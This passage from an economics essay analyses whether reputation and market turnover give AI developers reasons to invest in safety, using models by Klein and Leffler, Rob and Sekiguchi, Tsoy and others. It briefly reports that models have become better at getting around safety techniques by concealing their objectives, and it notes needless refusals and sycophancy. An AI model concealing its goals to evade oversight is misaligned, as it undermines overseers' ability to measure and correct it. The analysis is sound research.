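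Marvel and Ye (2008) also find this trade-off in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*. They find that high-quality sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but that trading trademarks lowers the return on their reputation while they are working. Filipovich (2000) finds that, in several models with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names never improves outcomes and sometimes makes them worse.

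Customers would also usually know when an AI company is sold. An earlier version of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* warns that the market for names can collapse if ownership changes become public. But Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, show that reputations can still sell if customers soon learn what the new owner is like.

Hakenes and Peitz's main example is the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients notice a new doctor. Privately insured patients bring in more money than others and are more likely to change doctors. A bad doctor who buys a practice full of them soon loses many, while a good doctor keeps them for years. Good doctors therefore bid more for such practices, which gives patients a reason to stay after a sale. A handbook that Hakenes and Peitz cite estimates that 30 percent of privately insured patients leave after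 a change of owner, yet practices with many privately insured patients sell at a premium.

Business customers can notice within weeks if a new owner lets a model's answers get worse, much as patients can notice if a doctor's treatment does. They can't learn from ordinary use whether the new owner has neglected research that would prevent a rare catastrophe, so a good record on that risk is much harder to sell than a record of reliability.

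### What buyers of an AI company can observe

Buyers can reward past safety investment only if they can tell that it happened and was worth something. Bebchuk and Stole (1994), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment*, show that these two kinds of ignorance have opposite effects when managers care about the current share price. If investors can't see how much a firm invests, managers invest too little, because a cut raises current profits and investors don't notice it. If investors can see the amount but not how productive it is, managers invest too much, because heavy spending suggests that the firm has good projects.

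Both problems could arise at one AI company. It can announce the size of its safety team or the share of its chips that the team uses, and investors may reward a large number even if the work achieves little. The company may also neglect work that outsiders can't see, such as checking whether a method would still work on a much stronger model. Published test results or outside inspections could help, but only if they measure what will matter after the sale.

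Even developers may struggle to measure how well aligned their models are. According to Nolan, Anthropic told prospective investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If that happens, a buyer would find it hard to tell a developer that had solved a long-term alignment problem from one that only appeared to have solved it, and would probably pay little more for the first developer's models.

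Better information would still not make buyers pay for benefits that go to other people. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Even if the filing described those risks fully, investors would have little financial reason to pay to reduce them.

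## Reputation as future income that careful firms protect

Customers can also reward a careful firm by paying more for products they trust, and they can leave a firm that lets them down, so a good reputation is worth money.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the prospect of losing future income makes a firm keep its promises about quality. They assumed that no court enforces those promises and that managers care only about wealth. In their model, buyers can't tell before purchase whether a product is better than a minimum standard. But they know which firm made it, and they share what they learn, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its future sales of high-quality products.

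Even these conditions don't guarantee quality. Suppose each customer buys one unit a year. A careful version of the product costs $60 to make, a careless version that looks the same costs $40, and competition has pushed the price down to $60. An honest firm never makes a profit at that price. A firm that switches to the careless version makes $20 a unit for one year and then loses its customers, but it was making no profit from them anyway. Every firm therefore cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than $40, so nobody sells the careful version.

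A price premium, meaning a price above the cost of supplying the promised quality, can solve the problem, because an honest firm collects the premium every year and a cheat collects it only once. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a premium of $2 is enough in this example, since $2 a year forever is worth the $20 that cheating would bring. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium exists under most plausible cost conditions. At an interest rate of 5 percent, it exists unless a cheat could increase its output more than twentyfold. Customers may still decide the careful version isn't worth the extra money. Klein and Leffler expect them to pay more readily for products such as drugs, where buying more of a poor version is no substitute for a good one.

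### The premium a short-lived firm needs

Klein and Leffler's basic model assumes that an honest firm stays in business forever. If everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, no price premium can keep it honest. It will cheat on that sale because it has no later ones to lose, so customers won't pay for quality then. That leaves the firm no reason to be honest on the sale before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. If nobody knows the date, a premium can still work, although some customers will buy from a firm in its last period and get a bad product. AI developers face this kind of uncertainty, since none knows when a rival will displace it.

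A simple extension, which is not in Klein and Leffler's paper, shows how much larger the premium must be when a firm may lose its position. Let m be the firm's total premium income per year and G its one-time gain from cheating. If the firm discounts at rate r and faces a displacement hazard of λ, its premium income is worth m/(r + λ) today. Honesty therefore pays, roughly, if

m / (r + λ) ≥ G

If G is $100 million and r is 0.10, a firm with a secure position needs $10 million a year in premiums to stay honest. The required premium rises to $20 million at a hazard of 0.1 and $60 million at 0.5. Firms can still be kept honest when turnover is faster, but customers have to pay them more.

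Growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler note that a firm needs a smaller premium if it expects demand for its product to grow. If premium income grows by 30 percent a year for as long as the firm keeps its position, then at a hazard of 0.5 the firm in this example needs only $30 million in the first year. A fast-growing AI developer may therefore have more reason to protect its reputation than its expected tenure alone suggests.

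The condition assumes that careful and careless firms face the same hazard, which isn't true in every market. In a model by Hörner that Jovanovic (2020) mentions in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, the threat of exit itself makes firms work hard.

### Building a good name at a loss

A new firm has no reputation to protect and must first build one. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, shows that the price premium also repays firms for what they spent on building their reputations.

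In Shapiro's model, customers pay a newcomer only the price of a minimum-quality product, whatever quality it supplies. In the example above, a newcomer that makes the careful version for $60 has to sell it for $40, so it loses $20 on its first sale to each customer. Once it has a good record it can charge $62, and the $2 premium gives it a 10 percent return on the $20 it lost. A firm can therefore charge a high price for a trusted product and still earn only ordinary profits over its whole life.

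Turnover makes this investment less attractive. At a displacement hazard of 0.5, a premium of $2 a year is worth only about $3.30 to a newcomer, which would have to lose $20 to get it. The newcomer would do better to sell the careless version for $40 than to build a reputation. Building one would break even only if the premium rose to $12, the same premium that keeps an established firm from cheating. If customers won't pay $72, the price that includes this premium, nobody supplies the careful version. High turnover can therefore leave a market without careful firms even if no firm breaks a promise.

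A legal minimum standard reduces the premium that firms need because a cheat saves less when it can't legally cut quality as far (Shapiro, 1980, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an earlier version of the article). If the cheapest legal product cost $50 to make instead of $40, the premium needed at a hazard of 0.5 would fall from $12 to $6. Customers who would have preferred the $40 product would lose out.

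### How buyers know that the premium is large enough

A price of $62 reassures buyers only if they know that the careful version costs about $60 to make. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, object that buyers often don't know this. If some less efficient firms had to spend $80 to make the careful version but could make the careless one for $40, they would need a price of $84 to have a reason to be honest. At $62, they would sell the careless version once and leave, so buyers who can't tell the two kinds of firm apart can't rely on the price.

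Rasmusen and Perri also ask why the premium would last. If established firms make a profit, new firms should want to enter and undercut them. Klein and Leffler expected firms to spend all of the profit on other forms of competition, such as advertising and luxurious shops. Rasmusen and Perri point out that nothing in the original model gives firms a reason to do so.

In the model, an efficient firm can spend $22 per customer when it enters on something conspicuous that it can't resell, such as an advertising campaign. An inefficient firm that planned to cheat would make only $22 from its single sale at $62, so it would gain nothing by copying the campaign. The efficient firm recovers the money from its premiums over many years. In this example the spending uses up the whole profit, so none is left to attract other firms.

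Undercutting doesn't work either, because a firm that offered the careful version for $61 would gain more from cheating than from honesty, and customers would know it. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that for this reason a price can stay above the cost of making one more unit despite competition.

This answer depends on what customers expect. Rasmusen and Perri describe another possible outcome, in which customers expect every new firm to cheat and so buy from none of them. No new firm enters, so none can prove the customers wrong.

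### Learning from successes and learning from failures

The models so far assume that a firm chooses quality afresh for each sale. In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) study products whose quality depends on past investment, as the safety of an AI system often does. They define a firm's reputation as the probability that customers assign to its product being good, and find that the firm's incentive to invest depends on how customers learn about quality.

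Customers may learn from successes that only a good product can produce, such as a biotech company's successful trial, an example from Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn. A success lifts any firm's reputation to the top, so firms with poor reputations gain most from investing, and well-regarded firms are tempted to invest less. If customers instead learn from failures that only a bad product can produce, such as exploding computer batteries, well-regarded firms invest most because a failure would destroy their reputation. A firm with a poor reputation has little left to protect, and a market can settle into different patterns depending on its history.

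AI safety mostly resembles the case of exploding batteries, because customers notice accidents more easily than they notice their absence. If so, the most trusted developers have the strongest incentive to be careful, and a developer that loses its reputation may stop investing in safety.

In the model, if customers learn only from successes, investment eventually disappears as old quality becomes obsolete faster. If they learn from failures, firms with good reputations can keep investing. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months can therefore still have an incentive to protect its reputation, provided it stays in business.

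### When a firm sees its end coming

A firm that is running out of money can see its exit coming, unlike a leader that a rival may suddenly overtake. In *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022), a firm can leave the market when its reputation has fallen too far. Customers learn from public breakthroughs, and the firm's revenue falls the longer it goes without one. Its investment first rises and then falls as time passes since the last breakthrough. In a 2015 version (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board), the firm neglects quality when it is about to leave.

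The firm in this model doesn't know how good its own product is. When it is close to leaving the market, investment can save it only if the product improves and a breakthrough reveals the improvement, both within a short time. That is so unlikely that the firm stops investing. Customers expect this, which lowers its reputation further and makes it leave sooner.

In a 2013 draft of their paper, however, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found that a firm that knows its own quality keeps investing until it closes, as long as investment is cheap enough. The firm sees at once when its product improves and can stay open until customers find out. Their example is a restaurant owner, who hears from diners every night whether the food is good. They contrast this with an academic, who may not know whether years of training will ever lead to an important paper. This finding comes from the draft, while the 2022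 article concerns products of unknown quality.

An AI developer can measure how often its chatbot invents facts and see within days whether a fix has worked, but it can't see whether an alignment method will work on a system that nobody has built. A start-up close to failure would therefore probably keep fixing visible faults, because that might win back customers or persuade an investor, and drop its safety research on future systems.

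### Which safety failures customers notice, and when

AI customers typically pay by the month or by the amount of text processed, so they can punish a developer quickly once they know something is wrong. Klein and Leffler's model implies that frequent purchases like these make cheating less tempting. But customers can't punish a failure they haven't noticed. Shapiro's 1980 paper shows that slow detection has the same effect as a higher interest rate. It mentions safety features as something buyers find hard to judge even after purchase.

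Adding the displacement hazard to Shapiro's analysis of delay shows how the two combine. If carelessness saves a firm s dollars a year and customers discover it after D years, the firm keeps both the saving and the premium until then. Honesty pays if the annual premium is at least

m ≥ s · (e<sup>(r+λ)D</sup> − 1)

The table gives the premium needed when carelessness saves $100 million a year and the discount rate is 10 percent.

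| Time until customers find out | Premium needed per year, λ = 0.1 | Premium needed per year, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1.7 million | $5.1 million |
| 1 year | $22 million | $82 million |
| 3 years | $82 million | $505 million |
| 5 years | $172 million | $1.9 billion |

A modest premium is enough to keep a firm careful, even in a market with high turnover, if customers discover carelessness within weeks, but the premium may have to be many times what the firm saves by being careless if they take years. Raising the turnover hazard from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the necessary premium if customers find out within a month and multiplies it by 11 if they take five years.

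Invented facts, bad advice and needless refusals belong near the top of the table because customers come across them in ordinary use and can often check an answer against their own records. Customers may not know which developer to blame, as with the travel agency's chatbot in Tsoy's example. But the agency knows who supplied the model and can switch, so the developer still has some reason to prevent these failures.

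A break-in or a leak of customers' data can damage a developer's reputation within a day of becoming public. The developer may know about it long before anyone else, which gives it a reason to hide the incident instead of preventing the next one. *Censorship and Reputation* (Hauser, 2023) models a firm that can do both to manage its reputation.

When criminals misuse a model, the victims are often not the developer's customers. They have no subscription to cancel, and they may never learn which model the criminals used. Trout concludes that market forces add to the pressure from liability when a product harms a firm's own customers, but put too little pressure on firms to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm other people.

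Customers may also blame AI companies in general for one developer's failure. Klein and Leffler warn that when buyers can't identify which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry shares the lost sales, so quality falls. If five equal developers shared the loss from one developer's carelessness, the careless one would bear only a fifth of it, and the premium would have to be five times as large to deter carelessness.

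Concern for reputation gives firms the least incentive to prevent misalignment that appears only in later, more capable systems. A developer that skips long-term alignment research this year can sell a model that works just as well today, so its customers have no reason to prefer a more careful rival. The neglect may matter three or five years later, when a much stronger system pursues goals that nobody intended. By then another company may be selling the leading systems. Customers would blame whichever company sold them the faulty one, and would struggle to trace the fault to research skipped years before.

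A careless developer may also go many years without a visible failure. Suppose its neglect saves $100 million a year and leads to a visible failure only once in 20 years on average. The premium needed to keep it careful would then be $400 million a year at a yearly displacement hazard of 0.1 and $1.2 billion at 0.5. In a shared catastrophe, customers may have no careful rival left to turn to. Conspicuous spending wouldn't help them identify careful developers in advance either, because a careless one that expected to escape notice for five years could also recover the cost of an advertising campaign.

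*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that a company that pays for safety teams and testing can't charge more for its products because buyers can't tell it from others that use the same marketing language. That is too pessimistic about failures that customers can see. A developer that earns a high margin because its model is the most capable would lose that margin if a scandal drove its customers away, even if none of them had ever paid extra for safety. But customers who need the most capable model may stay despite the scandal, in which case the margin gives the developer little reason to be careful.

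When customers can't see failures, they might look at a developer's safety practices instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these measures work in the long term. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes independent certification. If inspectors could expose neglected alignment research after one year instead of five, the premium needed at a hazard of 0.5 would fall from $1.9 billion to $82 million. Passing a test that only a well-aligned model could pass would also count as a public success, and the least trusted developers would have the most to gain from it. Inspectors would first need a test that a model couldn't pass by concealing its objectives.

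## When unsafe firms are the ones that lose their place

Careless firms may be more likely than careful ones to lose their position. If customers mainly abandon firms whose products fail or harm them, a firm can stay in the market longer by being careful, and the threat of turnover gives it a reason to invest in safety. Premise 4 of the short-horizon argument, that turnover shortens a firm's tenure however safe the firm is, would then be false.

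### Two kinds of displacement

Safety-dependent displacement happens when a firm loses its position because of its own poor safety, as when customers leave after an accident. Safety-independent displacement would happen no matter how safe the firm's products were, for example because a rival's model writes better code. Spending on safety can reduce the first risk but not the second.

Some losses are hard to classify. Suppose a developer spends two extra months testing a model, a rival releases a similar one meanwhile, and a tenth of the developer's customers switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. The developer lost these customers because of its safety work, not because its model was unsafe. They wanted the model that was available first, and would have left however safe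 the later one turned out to be.

This loss is therefore safety-independent, but it discourages safety work more than most such losses do, because a developer that loses customers through delay could have kept them by testing less. Testing less would not have kept customers who left because a rival had better researchers.

A customer may also leave for more than one reason. A bank might put up with a model's errors for a year and then switch when a cheaper model appears. To classify such a loss, we can ask whether the bank would have stayed if the original model had been safer, with the same price, abilities and release date.

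### Customers who switch after a bad result

*Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2004) models a market in which firms invest in quality only because they fear turnover. Two identical firms sell to the same customers in every period, and each secretly chooses how much to invest. Quality equals the firm's investment plus luck, so a careful firm sometimes delivers a bad product. Customers learn the quality only after buying.

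Customers expect one firm, the leader, to invest and the other, the follower, to invest nothing. They keep this belief as long as the leader's quality stays above a threshold, which Rob and Sekiguchi call the tolerance level. If the leader's quality falls below it, the firms swap places, and the former follower earns the higher profits. The leader invests to avoid this. The follower invests nothing because its quality doesn't affect when the firms swap.

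The leader chooses its investment, x, so that a little more would cost as much as it is worth:

c′(x) = δ · f · Δ / (1 − δ(1 − 2F))

The left side is the cost of a little more investment. On the right, δ is the discount factor (the value today of a dollar due next period), and Δ is how much more the leader earns per period than the follower. F is the probability that the leader loses its place in a given period, and f measures how much a little more investment lowers that probability.

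A higher F makes the lead less worth defending. The formula doubles F because a firm that loses the lead also regains it whenever the other firm loses it. A firm that expects to regain the lead quickly, as OpenAI has done several times, has less reason to fear losing it.

Rob and Sekiguchi calculated the outcome for one numerical example with strict buyers, who have a higher tolerance level, and lenient ones.

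| Discount factor | Buyers | Leader's investment | Average time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Lenient | 0.77 | 32 periods |
| 0.90 | Strict | 1.10 | 16 periods |
| 0.95 | Lenient | 1.02 | 41 periods |
| 0.95 | Strict | 1.34 | 21 periods |

At a discount factor of 0.90, strict buyers halve the leader's time in the lead, yet the leader invests 43 percent more in safety. Impatience also speeds up turnover, but it reduces investment. When buyers are strict, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 shortens the lead from 21 periods to 16 and cuts investment by 18 percent. Someone who compared markets only by turnover could therefore conclude either that faster turnover raises safety investment or that it lowers it.

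Rob and Sekiguchi prove more generally that the largest investment an equilibrium can support rises with firms' patience, as measured by the discount factor. A constant risk of leaving the market for reasons unrelated to safety would work much like a lower discount factor, because a firm earns next period's profits only if it is still in the market. The short-horizon argument can therefore hold when displacement doesn't depend on safety, even in a market where the threat of losing customers makes firms careful.

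Stricter buyers can either raise or lower investment in safety. They make it more likely that a little extra care will save the leader's position, but they also replace leaders more often, which makes the position less valuable. If luck follows a normal distribution and firms are patient enough, the second effect is larger, so stricter buyers reduce investment. This is because, under a normal distribution, a terrible result is much stronger evidence of neglect than a slightly disappointing one. Buyers who leave only after terrible results seldom punish a careful firm, while those who leave after every small disappointment often do.

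The model also has a worse equilibrium, in which customers expect neither firm to invest and neither does. Even in the better equilibrium, the follower does not invest. When Rob and Sekiguchi instead had customers switch based on the difference in quality between the two firms, they found no equilibrium in which both invest. The threat of turnover may give the market leader, but not its challenger, a reason to be careful.

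### Why customers need somewhere to go

A firm that customers trust completely may have little to fear from one failure. Suppose half of all firms are careful and satisfy a customer 95 percent of the time, while the others are careless and do so 75 percent of the time. After 20 good results in a row, a customer is 99.1 percent sure that the firm is careful. One bad result lowers this only to 95.8 percent, and the customer's estimate of the chance of a good result next time falls from 94.8 to 94.2 percent.

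A monopolist would lose almost nothing from such a small change, because its customers would blame the failure on bad luck, so it could save money by being less careful. Customers can work this out, so they can't rely on the firm to stay careful forever.

Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) shows how rivals can solve this problem. A rival with 21 good results in a row offers the customer a 94.9 percent chance of a good result. The advantage is tiny, but if the rival charges the same price and the customer can switch for free, the customer has no reason to stay. The first firm then loses the whole sale instead of a fraction of one percent of its price.

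In the equilibria Hörner concentrates on, customers leave a firm after a single bad result, and a firm that loses all its customers closes. Good firms work hard to avoid this, but some are unlucky and close anyway. With the numbers above, only 36 percent of careful firms would survive 20 periods. Demanding customers can therefore cause high turnover among careful firms.

The basic result fails if switching costs anything. Once customers are nearly certain that their supplier is good, one failure lowers their opinion too little to make switching worth even a small cost. Firms can also weaken the threat of losing customers by cutting prices after a failure to keep some of them. Hörner adds that competition is unlikely to make much difference when customers are poorly informed and firms find quality costly and difficult to control.

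Switching between AI models often takes businesses substantial engineering work. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year. Of those, 70 percent said the switch took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13 percent said it took almost no effort.

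Some of these companies may have moved to a newer model from the same supplier, so the survey doesn't measure how often developers lose customers. It does suggest that companies switch only for a substantial gain. A much more capable model may justify a month of engineering, but a slightly lower risk of a rare accident probably won't.

### Two hazards with opposite effects

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of displacement affect one firm. The firm earns $100 million a year before paying for safety, spends s million a year on safety and discounts at 10 percent. Its safety-independent hazard is λ<sub>0</sub>. Its safety-dependent hazard is m if it spends nothing on safety and falls by about a tenth with each extra million. If a displaced firm gets nothing, the firm is worth, in millions of dollars,

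Value = (100 − s) / (0.1 + λ<sub>0</sub> + m · e<sup>−0.1s</sup>)

The table gives the spending that makes the firm most valuable in four cases.

| Safety-independent hazard, λ<sub>0</sub> | Safety-dependent hazard without spending, m | Best safety spending per year | Expected tenure at that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $27.5 million | 7.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $17.9 million | 1.7 years |
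| 0.1 | 1.0 | $33.4 million | 7.4 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | $27.5 million | 1.7 years |

In the first case, the firm is worth about $313 million when it spends $27.5 million a year. Spending another $1 million a year would lower its yearly hazard by 0.0032, which is worth about $1 million a year to a firm of that value, so the extra spending would only just pay for itself.

If λ<sub>0</sub> rises to 0.5, a firm with the same safety spending is worth only about $115 million. Another $1 million of spending lowers the hazard by as much as before but saves the firm only $0.37 million a year, because it has less to lose, so the firm cuts its safety spending to $17.9 million.

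If m rises to 1 instead, another $1 million of safety spending removes twice as much hazard. The firm is worth slightly less than in the first case, about $275 million, but that extra million saves it $1.76 million a year, so it raises its safety spending to $33.4 million. Displacement that doesn't depend on safety reduces the value of protecting the firm's position, whereas a stronger reaction to poor safety makes safety spending more effective at protecting it.

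Expected tenure is almost the same in the first and third cases, although a firm that neglected safety would lose its place nearly twice as fast in the third. The firm responds to the greater threat by spending enough on safety to avoid most of it. A strong threat from customers may therefore barely show up in turnover statistics.

In this formula, the best spending depends only on m divided by 0.1 + λ<sub>0</sub>. Raising λ<sub>0</sub> from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the denominator, so m, customers' reaction to neglect, must also triple to keep safety spending at $27.5 million. In the last row, which shows this case, the firm expects to last less than two years but spends as much on safety as one that expects to last more than seven.

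Safety spending may also delay new releases, making a firm more likely to lose its place. If each $1 million spent on safety raises the hazard by 0.002 a year in this way, the best spending in the first case falls from $27.5 million to about $21.5 million, even though customers punish poor safety just as much.

Customers may react so weakly to some kinds of safety work that a firm does best to spend nothing on them. When λ<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, this happens if complete neglect would raise the yearly hazard by less than about 0.022, and when λ<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.067. Faster turnover that is unrelated to safety can therefore lead a firm to stop spending on risks that a more secure firm would have covered.

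### Developers and the companies that use their models

Many people use AI through another company's product, so after an accident they may punish that company instead of the developer. Tsoy models one provider of an AI model and several competing client firms that build it into their services. When accidents happen, the clients face fines or damage to their reputations. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals.

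The client counts those captured sales as a gain, but they add nothing to the industry's total profit. Competition therefore generally makes clients invest more in safety than would maximise that total. If five clients offer close substitutes, rated 0.9 on Tsoy's substitutability scale from 0 to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that a small reduction in one client's costs is worth 4.3 times as much to that client as to the whole industry. If doubling safety-training data halves accident costs, each client aims for about twice as much data as would be best for joint profits.

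More competitors don't always mean more safety, because each client also sells less. With equally close substitutes, raising the number of clients from two to ten lowers each one's target for safety data by 38 percent. The provider has more reason to invest when it has more clients, since one improvement to its model benefits them all. With enough clients, its larger investment can outweigh their smaller ones.

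The provider may still invest too little, because it collects only part of the gain from a safer model through access fees and its clients keep the rest. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and some cost of switching between them. Competition in this market lowers the fees but leaves safety investment unchanged.

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and assumes that access to AI doesn't let one client drive the others out of business. It supports the idea that firms become more careful when poor safety reduces their sales, but it doesn't cover markets in which firms quickly disappear.

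Safety rules for a developer's clients can change what the developer does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a general-purpose developer that invests in a model's safety and performance, and a specialist client that then improves the model for a particular use. They share the revenue. In one example with equal shares, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5.

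Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.45, below its current 0.5. In the model, the developer's best response is to stop investing in safety. The specialist then has to do all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum, so safety falls to 0.45. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as in this example, and both firms would otherwise have good reason to invest in both safety and performance, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

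Rules for both firms can work much better. In the same example, requiring the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1 makes the product safer and both firms better off. Each firm would like the other to do more, but without the rule neither can trust the other's promise to do so.

Tsoy doesn't find that weak rules backfire. A likely reason is how the developer is paid. In Tsoy's model, clients agree on the fee after the developer has invested, so they pay more if its work saves them the cost of making the model safe. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the developer gets a fixed share of revenue and no reward for saving the specialist money. A developer has more reason to do safety work if its clients can judge that work before they negotiate.

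### Why customers leave AI developers

Most developers that lose the technical lead don't lose it for being unsafe. Epoch AI's index measures only capability, so a developer can lose first place however safe its models are. Some leaders may have fallen behind because they spent longer on testing, but they wouldn't have lost the lead for being unsafe either.

Consumers also seem to follow new releases. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Between 20 and 45 percent of paying customers stayed for a year, depending on the provider. If customers leave at a constant rate, the yearly hazard of losing any one of them is between 0.8 and 1.6, well above the hazard of about 0.5 for business customers.

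Switching increased around major model releases, which suggests that many customers wanted a better model. But card records don't include customers' reasons, and someone already worried about a product's safety might wait for a good alternative before leaving. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that the number of consumers paying for Claude had grown about 75 percent since January, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of them chose it for safety.

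An experiment can separate these motives better. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that flattered and agreed with users more. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic version for a future task, a difference that may be due to chance. They were 5.6 points more likely to want a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 than one based on the older GPT-4o. Users may dislike a mild safety fault but care much more about having the newer model.

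Businesses react when AI products disappoint them. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) describes a global survey in which 74 percent of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing AI agent after deploying it. The developer loses revenue when this happens, so it has some reason to prevent the failures that lead to withdrawals. But a company that withdraws an agent may keep buying the developer's other services or try again with the developer's next model.

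Buyers who want a safer model can find differences between models. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) tested how models under commercial pressure treated users. Grok 4.1 told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and Gemini 3 Pro assured a user with diabetes that a supplement full of sugar was safe for them. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with no failures that the study classed as catastrophic.

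Small tests can easily miss such differences. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gave each model ten safety evaluations. The best and worst models' average scores were 34 points apart, but no model was significantly better or worse than the others after a correction for the number of comparisons. A buyer would need to test each model about 2,300 times to have an 80 percent chance of telling one that fails once in 100 tries from one that fails twice. Few buyers are likely to do this themselves, and rarer failures would require many more tests.

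Customers can also punish a developer for being too cautious, as complaints to Anthropic about refused requests suggest. If safeguards drive customers away, spending more on safeguards raises the risk of displacement, as delay does. Developers can reduce this conflict by making safeguards more precise, which is also a safety investment.

Poor safety may sometimes threaten a whole company. Character.AI is a plausible example because lawsuits preceded its bankruptcy, although it had also lost its founders. We can't estimate the risk to other developers from one company's failure.

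On this evidence, the technical lead changes hands mostly for reasons unrelated to safety, and much of the switching by customers probably is unrelated to safety too. Developers still have reason to fix faults that customers notice, because businesses withdraw products that perform badly. Developers have much less to fear from neglecting safety research on future systems, because customers can't see that neglect.

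## Research and development when the discoverer expects to be replaced

Customers can't reward research they don't see, but a developer may still profit from it if the results give the developer an advantage over rivals. Economists have studied how expecting to lose such an advantage affects a firm's research.

### A discovery earns money until the next one

In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model of growth in which each discovery makes the previous one obsolete. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, give a simple version. One firm sells the best product and earns a monopoly profit. Other people look for a better one, and whoever finds it takes the whole market. The value of making the next discovery is

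V<sub>k+1</sub> = π<sub>k+1</sub> / (ρ + λz)

where π<sub>k+1</sub> is the yearly profit from the discovery, ρ is the interest rate and z is the amount of labour that goes into research. In this formula λ alone stands for the productivity of research, meaning the number of discoveries a year from each unit of labour. The displacement hazard is λz.

The formula has the same form as the present value of a safety programme that pays at once, except that the hazard now comes from other people's research. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a discovery that earns $100 million a year would be worth $2 billion if nobody improved on it. At a replacement rate of 0.25 a year, it is worth $333 million. If people expect twice as much research to follow, the rate rises to 0.5 and the value falls to $182 million. Expecting more research in the future therefore reduces research today, because fewer people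 find it worth doing.

Markets with fast turnover can still have a lot of research. Suppose each discovery makes the product 20 percent better, the interest rate is 5 percent and the monopolist's profit equals its wage bill. If a unit of research labour produces 0.5 discoveries a year, 50 percent of all labour goes into research in the model, and a leader lasts four years on average. If research becomes twice as productive, a leader lasts only 1.9 years on average, but the share of labour in research rises to 52 percent. The share rises because each researcher makes discoveries twice as often, which slightly outweighs the fall in the value of each discovery.

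Capability research may speed up while safety research does not. In this example, a safety method that gives its owner an advantage would then lose 48 percent of its value and take just as long to find. If AI tools also doubled the speed of safety research, that would slightly more than make up for the loss.

### Close rivals and laggards

In the 1992 model, the current leader does no research because a new discovery would partly replace profits it already earns, while an outsider has no such profits to replace. Real leaders do plenty of research, so *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses a model in which firms advance step by step. It finds that tougher competition can either raise or lower innovation.

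Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. When competition is tough, level firms earn little, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. This is the escape-competition effect. A firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can lead, and it does less research when competition is tough because it would earn little after catching up. This is the Schumpeterian effect, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that monopoly profits reward innovation.

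The table applies their equations to an industry in which a leader keeps half of all sales as profit and a laggard catches up by copying at a rate of 0.3 a year.

| Competition | Discoveries per year, each level firm | Discoveries per year, laggard | Share of time the firms are level | Total advances per year, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.79 |
| Intermediate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.80 |
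| Strongest | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.79 |

As competition increases, total innovation rises and then falls, in an inverted U. Firms spend more of their time neck and neck when competition is weak, and in that position more competition leads them to innovate more. When competition is strong, one firm is usually behind and discouraged from innovating. In this example, total innovation changes little, but research shifts heavily from laggards to close rivals.

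Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested the prediction on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and took thinner profit margins to mean more competition. Patenting rose with competition until margins fell to about 5 percent, then declined. Because successful innovation can change margins, they also used policy changes that altered competition in some industries before others: privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the UK's competition authority. Patenting still rose and then fell as competition increased. Research spending followed the same pattern, but that result came from far fewer observations and was not statistically significant.

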